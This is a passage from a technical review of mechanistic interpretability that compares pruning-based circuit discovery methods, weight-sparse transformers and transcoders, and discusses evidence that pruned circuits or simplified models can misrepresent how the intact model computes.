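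Conmy and colleagues adapted this method for circuits. They dropped the classifier, used the same loss as ACDC and allowed corrupted activations in place of zeros. They turned whole nodes on or off, so the resulting circuit contains every edge between the nodes it keeps.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, has a switch z for each edge. If y is a component's output on the clean prompt and ỹ its output on the corrupt one, the edge delivers

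z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ.

Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the algorithm must store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total, which takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also added switches for whole nodes, because it was hard to get small circuits with edge switches alone. During training, z can lie between 0 and 1, so a component can receive a blend that it would not get if the edge were either kept or ablated. The final cutoff can therefore change how the circuit behaves.

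On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It recovered the true circuits of both tracr networks perfectly. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit with only 0.04% of the edges, about 1,500, that matched the full model's performance on true-or-false expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuits on prompts they had not used in the search, which earlier work had not done. Testing on new prompts protects against overfitting to particular prompts, but a circuit that exploits the replacement activations can still pass because the test inserts the same kind of activation.

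DiscoGP can learn switches for individual weights as well as edges. Its objective has a third term, which penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. So when deleting a DiscoGP circuit ruins performance, this is partly because the method selects for circuits with that effect.

| Method | What it switches off | Replacement | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | edges | corrupted activations | one edge at a time |
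| Subnetwork probing | weights, neurons or layers | zeros | random, partly continuous switches |
| Edge Pruning | edges | corrupted activations | the same kind of switches, with a target size |
| DiscoGP | edges and weights | zeros | learned switches, with a penalty on the complement |
| Gao and colleagues | neurons and channels | averages over pretraining data | on-or-off switches with an approximate gradient |

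DiscoGP is the only one of the four older methods that researchers still run as a main tool in 2026, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes its reported performance as state of the art. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still used subnetwork probing in nearly its original form. Researchers also still use the test procedures from ACDC and Edge Pruning, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) largely follows when evaluating circuits. EAP and a refinement of it serve as baselines in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which reports a method for image models that reaches similar accuracy with about a tenth of the edges.

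### Pruning a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues changed the model as well as the search. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at each node location.

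Their nodes are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel of the residual stream at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For each task, they then found a circuit as follows:

1. Give each node a number τ between −1 and 1. The node is on when τ is positive. Otherwise its activation stays at its pretraining mean, for every prompt and token position.
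2. Run the task and compute the loss plus a small charge for each node that is on.
3. Update every τ by gradient descent. The network runs with switches that are fully on or off, but the gradient calculation pretends that each one is a smooth sigmoid. This stand-in slope is called a surrogate gradient.
4. After training, find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.
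5. Fit a scale and a shift for the final logits, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated.
6. Let an automatic search tune the settings, such as the learning rate and the charge per node, over 256 runs for each pairing of a model and a task.

Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the adjustment in step 5 is justified in general. It can let a circuit pass even if its preference for the right answer is much weaker than the model's. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the circuit prefers the right one by a logit difference of 1. It gives that answer a probability of 73%, so its loss is 0.31 and it misses the target. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same circuit passes.

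The repeated runs in step 6 also increase the risk of finding deletions that happen to help. Early runs gave poor results, and later ones did much better. Still, the learned masks produced much smaller circuits than a method that kept only the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

### Circuits about 16 times smaller

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues tuned the search separately for each model, so extra effort on the sparse model does not explain the gap.

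Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours the sparse model. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that could be connected by a weight is. In a model where only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the same number of randomly chosen nodes would have about a thousandth as many edges between them. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to read, but the 16-fold difference doesn't establish that the sparse model uses fewer steps or nodes.

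The best examples are small. The quote-closing circuit needs 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and a second is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which type of quote closes it.

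In this account, the head's query at the last token is constant, so it always matches quotes. Gao and colleagues checked this on general Python code by fixing the query at one value. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The query is therefore not quite constant on general code, but treating it as constant preserves most of the head's contribution.

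Their circuits also passed the reverse test, which is fairer here than for DiscoGP because their objective doesn't reward passing it. But a circuit with one essential node and several irrelevant ones would also pass.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

The strongest evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". It works by averaging:

1. An attention channel responds to each opening bracket.
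2. The head attends almost equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of that signal over the text. It writes this average to one channel of the residual stream.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head raises the logit for "]]".

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much text there is. Suppose the threshold is 0.15.

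| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit predicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two kinds of error. When they put an unmatched bracket in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". They also made nested lists very long, and the unpruned model wrongly predicted "]". The effect followed the size of the activation in the channel that carries the average. Ordinary models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists.

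These results say much more about the intact model than a low loss after pruning does. The odds that the model really uses the proposed circuit change according to

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | the model uses the circuit) / P(result | it does not).

A low loss after pruning is very weak evidence that a circuit shows how the model computes, because the algorithm searches until it reaches the target loss and usually succeeds whether or not the circuit does. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. A circuit's small size is better evidence, since an optimiser can't reduce every task to a dozen nodes, but the algorithm also selects for small size.

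No one selected the bracket circuit for its mistakes on long lists. We would have no particular reason to expect those mistakes from a model that matched each opening bracket with its closing one. The test on long lists also ran the whole network on ordinary text, so neither frozen activations nor the adjustment to the logits could have caused the mistakes.

Together, the tests make a good case that the model decides by averaging brackets. Long lists might be hard for any small model, which would also explain why the dense models failed, but general difficulty doesn't predict the opposite mistake that the stray bracket caused on a flat list. The link with the channel's activation also points to averaging in particular. The tests don't confirm every node in the circuit, since other circuits could compute the same average.

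The published description also omits parts that the model uses. To simplify it, Gao and colleagues removed some components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. For example, a second attention layer amplifies the average, so they deleted that layer's contribution and strengthened the first layer's. To check that the second signal was redundant, they replaced it with a multiple of the first throughout the pretraining data. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the second signal to zero. The published description has 7 nodes and 4 edges and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons.

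The researchers chose three circuits for this kind of study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Success with brackets therefore doesn't show that the circuits for the other tasks are equally accurate. Jacob Drori, who repeated the pruning work with his own sparse models, disputes that such circuits are faithful in general.

### Getting sparse circuits from ordinary models

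Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change for a task about colons had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

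Yan and colleagues approximate an existing weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, rather than training a new model. Each unit between A and B reads from a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. They rank these units by estimated importance to a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and freeze the rest at their mean activation. With replacements that had nearly the same loss before pruning, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from other methods, both on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They measure each circuit against the modified network, so the score excludes any error in the approximation.

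Arora and colleagues searched the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for those that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between a singular and a plural prompt by a gradient that estimates its effect on the answer, then kept the neurons with the highest scores. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier researchers had found much larger circuits, partly because they used the combined output of each MLP. Using the individual neurons inside each MLP made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

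This method ranks neurons instead of searching over combinations of them, so it has fewer chances to find deletions that happen to cancel out. Arora and colleagues also tested neurons while the rest of the model ran normally. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found groups of neurons for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. Intervening on one of the six groups, the one for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer.

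The circuits have few neurons but many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges between neurons on the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The quote circuit in the weight-sparse model had 9 edges, though the tasks and definitions differ, so the ratio means little. Even so, a list of 200 important neurons is far from a readable algorithm, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

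Another approach is to make the activations sparse from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains language models whose MLPs keep only their most active neurons, and reports that these neurons mostly respond to a single concept and form compact circuits.

### Single weights over the whole training distribution

A weight that seems to have a simple role in a circuit found for one task might do something quite different on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested for this without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

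To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule held. If CE₀ is the model's normal loss, CE_f the loss in this test and ΔCE the increase when the weight is missing everywhere, then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE.

A good rule should have a recovery close to 1, and the opposite rule, which restores the weight everywhere else, should have a recovery close to 0. A weight passed if its rule's recovery was at least 0.75 and the opposite rule's was at most 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything.

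They tested the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights they sampled.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
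| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and an optimiser searching for small circuits cannot have caused the difference. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these weights may have a role that depends on meaning or on distant text, which the rules could not express. The absolute figures varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

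Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule predicts when a weight matters but not what it computes. So their result makes it more plausible that the parts of a weight-sparse model have stable roles, but it doesn't confirm the circuits that pruning builds from those parts.

### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Sparse weights don't always simplify a model's circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover some of its accuracy. Gao and colleagues' models, by contrast, were sparse for most of their training. Zhang used their kind of mask to find a circuit for each of 100 image classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

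| | Original model | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the circuit, relative to the original | 1 | about 1/3 | about 1/9 |
| Share of the model's remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Share of the model's nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did. At equal fidelity to their own models, they contained slightly more nodes than before pruning. A circuit can therefore lose edges without using fewer nodes, which suggests that the 16-fold figure for language models should be accompanied by a node count. Siyu Zhang thinks the two studies differ because of how the models were trained. A model that is sparse while it learns can organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas later pruning removes connections from a computation that already exists. No one has yet tested this explanation by training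 the same image classifier with sparse weights from scratch.

The study also provides good evidence for learned masks. Zhang removed 70% of the original classifier's weights without further training, which reduced its accuracy, and then restored only the weights in one class's circuit. Over all 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the fall in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, from random nodes, or from elsewhere in the model reversed at most 42%. For the alligator class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the weights were removed and returned to 92% when the circuit was restored.

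The algorithm found these circuits in the intact model, and its objective did not include repairing a damaged one. The repairs, like the bracket errors, are therefore evidence beyond the pruning score. They support the view that the alligator circuit contains what the class depends on. But the circuit has about 12,000 nodes, and the test does not show how the model recognises an alligator.

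## The case that pruning can build a circuit the model does not use

The bracket and alligator circuits passed tests that their pruning algorithms had not optimised for. In February 2026, Jacob Drori ran tests of this kind on circuits from his own weight-sparse models, and many of the circuits failed. They were small, accurate and easy to read, but parts of them behaved differently from the same parts of the intact model.

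Drori's worry came from work in 2019, when two groups of researchers found that they could make an untrained network recognise images just by deleting some of its weights.

### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, gave small networks random weights and did not train them. Instead, they trained a number for each weight that set the probability of keeping it. These numbers determined a mask, which set the weights that were not kept to zero. Without a mask, or with a random one, such a network's accuracy is at chance, or about 10% when there are ten classes.

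| Images | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |

The simple rule kept the weights that were large and had their original sign at the end of a separate training run. Rescaling enlarges the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones, so if a layer keeps a quarter of its weights, they become four times as large. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is itself a form of training. It changes a network's weights as training does, but each weight has only two possible values.

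In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) did the same with larger networks and a harder set of photographs, ImageNet. They kept 30% of the 69 million weights in an untrained network and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network with about as many weights as they had kept.

They explain this by the number of subnetworks available. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S of them, the probability that none is good enough is roughly

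(1 − q)^S.

Suppose the chance q that a given subnetwork is good is one in a billion. A network with 40 weights has 2^40 subnetworks, or about a trillion, so we would expect around a thousand good ones. This argument is rough because subnetworks share weights and so are not independent, but the experiments fit it. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Accuracy also rose when the network was widened and the mask kept the same number of weights.

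A circuit search has far fewer options. The number of ways to choose 10 nodes from 10,000 has 34 digits, while the number of ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights has about 18 million digits. A 10-node circuit is therefore much less likely to work by luck than a mask on an untrained classifier. But a trained language model is full of components that already compute something useful, and a search can combine them in ways that the model does not.

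A commenter under Drori's post compared the image results to finding a usable screw among enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, which wouldn't prove that looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose. The commenter also asked whether the results were just an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that learn well when trained. Drori replied that nobody had trained the subnetworks in the results he cited, and the commenter conceded the point.

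The commenter's broader point still holds after the correction. A low loss from a pruned circuit is some evidence about the model, but it is weaker evidence if the same search also succeeds on networks where there is nothing to find, as it partly did on Conmy and colleagues' networks with shuffled weights.

### Drori's replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on short stories, one dense and three weight-sparse. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. He then searched for circuits on three tasks, using nearly the same pruning method as Gao and colleagues.

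| Task | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when rita went to the woods," | "he" or "she" |
| Simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" or "her" |
| Questions | "why do you want that key" | question mark or full stop |

His main change was to set the deleted nodes to zero instead of their mean. He had tried both, and zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

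Drori reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues on two of the tasks, pronouns and IOI, where all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the questions task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. He counted nodes, whereas the 16-fold figure from Gao and colleagues is for edges, so his result is evidence that weight-sparse training can reduce the number of nodes too.

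The circuits also made sense when he read them. In the IOI circuit, for example, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. One node in its output is positive if that name is female and negative if it is male, and the node lowers the logit for "him". This is a sensible way to choose the pronoun. But Drori based this explanation on activations from the pruned model, so it was still unclear whether the intact model did the same.

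### A circuit for a nonsense task

In his first test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. For example, the correct continuation of "when leo went to the woods," became "is". Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the right word. The circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.

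The circuit can't show how the model does this task, because training on ordinary stories would not teach the model to do it. Deleting nodes created the behaviour. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, which Drori found somewhat reassuring, so circuit size is still somewhat informative. But a researcher with no nonsense task for comparison would not find 30 nodes suspicious.

The test does not show that pruning can produce arbitrary behaviour, because the model already distinguishes male from female names and the search only had to connect that signal to two unusual words. A stricter version would assign the ten names to the two words at random, so the circuit would have to make a distinction that the model does not otherwise use.

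### Attention and nodes that change after pruning

The real pronoun circuit was accurate but left out a step. It uses a single attention head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token.

The pruned circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose one of them has a value of 7 at "rita" and 0 at the other six tokens in "when rita went to the woods,". The average over all seven tokens is 1, so the head still passes on information about gender when it attends equally to every token. In the intact model, the head also moves many other values, and equal attention would mix in whatever those contain at the other six tokens. Drori concludes that the original model could not have used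 this shortcut and that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the model did.

He also compared individual nodes before and after pruning.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, first layer | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| IOI, output of second-layer attention | depends on the gender of the first name and lowers the logit for "him" | does not depend on the first name at the last token |
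| Questions, output of second-layer MLP | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | does not distinguish questions from statements at the last token |

The first case is the least worrying. If the node is near zero for the other gender in both models, its value is higher for male names than for female names in both, and pruning has only shifted it by a constant. The other two cases are much harder to reconcile with the idea that a circuit shows how the model works. In the intact model, neither node carries the last-token information that the circuit's explanation relies on, so anyone who studied only the pruned model would give both nodes the wrong role.

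### One hundred searches for the same circuit

The last test was about new prompts. In the IOI task the pronoun should match the first name, so "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two names had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name

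The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

The model Drori used for this test was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. He ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these put almost no probability on the right answer for same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

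Both rules gave the same answers on the pruning data, so a search that rewarded only right answers did nothing to favor the model's own rule. It is more surprising that pruning could build a circuit for the wrong rule at all. The model may use both names to some extent, since it did slightly better when both rules gave the same answer. If so, pruning could have isolated a minor influence on the model's answers and made it the whole circuit.

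Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would have excluded the wrong circuits, but only a researcher who had already thought of that ambiguity would have known to add them. Testing the finished circuit's predictions on the intact model is a more general check. Gao and colleagues did this with long lists and stray brackets, and a comparable test on same-gender prompts would have exposed Drori's wrong circuits. Results also vary between runs, so a researcher who runs the search once can't tell which kind of circuit it has found.

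### How rescaling helps a small circuit

Drori identified one way a small circuit can do better than it should. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a layer. Deleting most of the network makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation multiplies what is left by a larger factor.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 to the stream in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole stream has size 100. A circuit keeps only 2 of these nodes, which leaves a stream of size 5.

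| | Signal for the right answer | Size of the stream | Signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Circuit with the original scale | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The circuit has a tenth of the signal, but twice as much after rescaling. Similarly, enlarging the remaining weights in the image classifiers raised their accuracy on the small photographs from 65.4% to 71.7%.

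To prevent this, Drori recorded the scale that the intact model used on each prompt and imposed it on the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. He thinks researchers should impose the scale this way, but doing so did not reliably give better circuits. On same-gender prompts, the IOI circuits improved in the larger of two sparse models but, to his surprise, got worse in the smaller one. He had tuned the search once for each model and reused the settings in all 100 runs, so the settings may have happened to work better for one model.

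### How deletions can cancel out

The commenter who warned that pruning can exploit deletions that cancel out works on parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components so that any one input should need only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first form of this method. The commenter's team had seen problems like Drori's when pruning graphs of such components.

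A network with three components and two inputs shows how such deletions can mislead. The output is the sum of the three.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | +3 | −3 |
| Component B | −3 | +3 |
| Component C | +1 | +1 |
| Full model | 1 | 1 |
| A alone, others at zero | 3 | −3 |
| A alone, others at their mean | 4 | −2 |

The full model gives the same output for both inputs. A's output differs between them, but B always cancels the difference. If a pruning algorithm deletes B and C, the remaining circuit distinguishes the inputs perfectly. Someone who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would conclude that the full model distinguishes them too.

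Replacing B with its average does not solve this. B averages 0 over the two inputs, so this removes the cancellation just as setting B to zero does. Resampling B and C from a random input helps somewhat. The output is then 7 or 1 on the first input and 1 or −5 on the second, so the circuit can tell the two inputs apart only half the time.

Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's would expose this problem, unless the model can also do the task in another way. If we add a component D that outputs +2 on the first input and −2 on the second, the full model gives 3 and −1, and the sign of its output identifies the input. A alone still gives 3 and −3, so its answers always match the model's, even though the model's answer comes from D. One remedy the commenter proposed is to let an adversary choose which other components to delete. The adversary would leave B running, and the circuit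 consisting of A would fail.

Trained networks may rarely contain components that cancel so exactly, though some cancel partially, as the Negative Name Movers and Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. The commenter reported the team's experience without giving figures, so it is hard to say how often a pruning algorithm exploits such pairs. But the pairs don't have to be common if the algorithm can search a large network for the few that help.

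### Whether the zeros were to blame

Defenders of pruning can point out that Drori set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean activations. Drori partly accepts this and now thinks that means might have given more faithful circuits. With means, however, the pronoun circuit would have had around 100 nodes, which is a lot for choosing between "he" and "she".

It is also unclear how far Drori's preference for zeros carries over to other models. It surprised one commenter, whose own experiments had generally found smaller circuits with means. Drori's models had only two layers and were trained on stories, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Python code. Neither Drori nor the commenter tested whether this explains the difference.

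The missing experiment is to repeat all four tests with means and with resampled activations. Drori's post compares zeros and means only by circuit size. There are reasons to expect different results from different tests:

- **Nonsense task.** Means leave the rest of the network closer to its usual state, so building an artificial circuit might take more nodes. The useful figure would be the gap between the nonsense task and the real one.
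- **Uniform attention.** Means might not help. The mean is the same for every token, so a head whose queries and keys are all frozen would normally still give every token equal weight. Resampled keys could differ from token to token.
- **Changed roles.** Means would preserve any constant that a node normally receives, which might restore the first node in Drori's comparison. It is less clear that they would restore the other two.
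- **Same-gender prompts.** Changing the replacement does not make the pruning data any less ambiguous, so some runs could still find the wrong rule.

If the failures disappeared under mean ablation, they would be evidence against zero ablation more than against pruning. If they persisted, they would apply much more directly to the published circuits.

Drori criticizes only the pruning algorithm, not weight-sparse training. He did not test the bracket circuit, so his results give no direct evidence about it. Gao and colleagues say in the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of their paper that their work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor". That is a fair description of the follow-up tests on brackets, but it would be too generous for a circuit supported only by a low loss and a small size, since Drori's wrong circuits had both.

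Drori wanted a better measure of faithfulness but found none that satisfied him. He tried ranking the intact model's nodes by how much the loss rose when he deleted each one, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. He suspects that they mainly keep activations in their usual range, in which case a circuit could reasonably leave them out.

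### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

The same-gender failures resemble an earlier finding about a different way of simplifying models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the queries and keys of an attention head, as researchers often do to make them easier to study, rather than deleting components to reach a target loss. They then compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

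In one experiment, small two-layer transformers learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. They worked out how deeply nested each position was, then attended to the most recent unmatched bracket. One simplified version of the model kept only the four directions along which the queries and keys varied most. It made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

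The errors suggest that the simplification discards finer distinctions the model uses to handle new patterns, because those distinctions account for little of the variation. The directions with the most variation encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar patterns. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

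A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on new bracket patterns, but did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another, so passing Drori's same-gender test would not be enough to establish that a circuit is right.

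Four-layer models trained on Java code showed a similar effect. Simplifying a single head changed the model's predictions more often in other programming languages than in Java. The effect was largest for a head that helps to repeat earlier words. When the original model predicted a repeated word correctly, the simplified model made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% of the time in other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

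These results show that a simplified model can diverge from the original on new inputs whenever the simplification keeps what matters on one set of inputs but discards what matters on others, even if no optimiser has searched for deletions that happen to work. Friedman and colleagues changed one part of one small model at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

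### Cross-layer transcoders and missing steps

Some methods describe a model without deleting any of it. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It is trained to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one layer, while in a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use the features to draw graphs of how a model arrives at an answer.

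Drori expected such graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, because the way researchers prune them does not directly optimise the final loss, but he wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a different problem, which arises when the transcoder is trained. The study used a small network that its researchers had written by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes

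(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network does this in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a can differ from b and c from d. A neuron in the second layer then checks whether both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it used no second-layer features. Its eight active features all read directly from the inputs. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, as in a lookup table, and contributed directly to the final output. An ordinary transcoder for each layer recovered both steps.

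The training objective favours the shortcut because it rewards accurate outputs and penalises active features. Letting an active feature contribute to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature. Some versions also penalise the size of each feature's contributions, but they calculate one penalty across all the layers. If a feature contributes with strength 1 to each of nine layers, the penalty is √9 = 3, whereas separate penalties for the nine layers would add up to 9.

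The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had a fairly even spread. The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a standard software licence. With ordinary transcoders, the model seemed to combine general features for lists of verbs with some memorised text, while with the cross-layer transcoder it seemed to rely almost entirely on memory. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests these features are real. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge the cross-layer version could be right.

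A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, gives another constructed example, in which a network computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons and a transcoder departs from that mechanism. These examples extend Drori's concern beyond deletion. A method that rewards accurate outputs from few parts without checking the steps in between may find a shorter computation than the model's own.

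One commenter on the cross-layer study doubted that this matters unless the shortcut makes wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. The handwritten network shows why the difference in method can still matter. The transcoder gives the same answers as the network on all 16 possible inputs, but someone who relied on the transcoder to explain the network would wrongly expect the network to keep working after they cut the connection between the two layers.

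## Whether faithfulness scores pick the better circuit

In Drori's 100 searches for an IOI circuit, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those used the wrong rule. Researchers with several circuits for one behaviour usually keep the one with the best faithfulness score, and most search algorithms choose what to keep in a similar way. This works only if the better circuit gets the better score. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether it does.

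### Pairs of circuits of equal size

They used four language-model tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, the docstring task, and one in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. They also used ten small transformers from InterpBench, a collection Gupta and colleagues released in 2024. Each of these has a known circuit because its builders specified the computation in advance.

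Geng and colleagues took the known or published circuit for each task as a reference and made variants by swapping some of its parts for the same number from outside it. The swaps ranged from one part to 75% of the circuit's parts, with up to 30 variants for each size of swap. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, and no search algorithm could exploit the score.

Each circuit S then received two numbers, from separate sets of 100 prompts:

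F(S) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the intact model's)

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model

The faithfulness score, F, was computed in three versions, which replace activations outside the circuit with resampled activations, averages or zeros. Q measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and always uses resampled activations. A circuit scores higher on Q if it repeats the model's mistakes, except on Greater-Than, where any year above the starting year counts as correct.

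Let B be the circuit in a pair with the higher Q, and W the one with the lower Q. The score misranks the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

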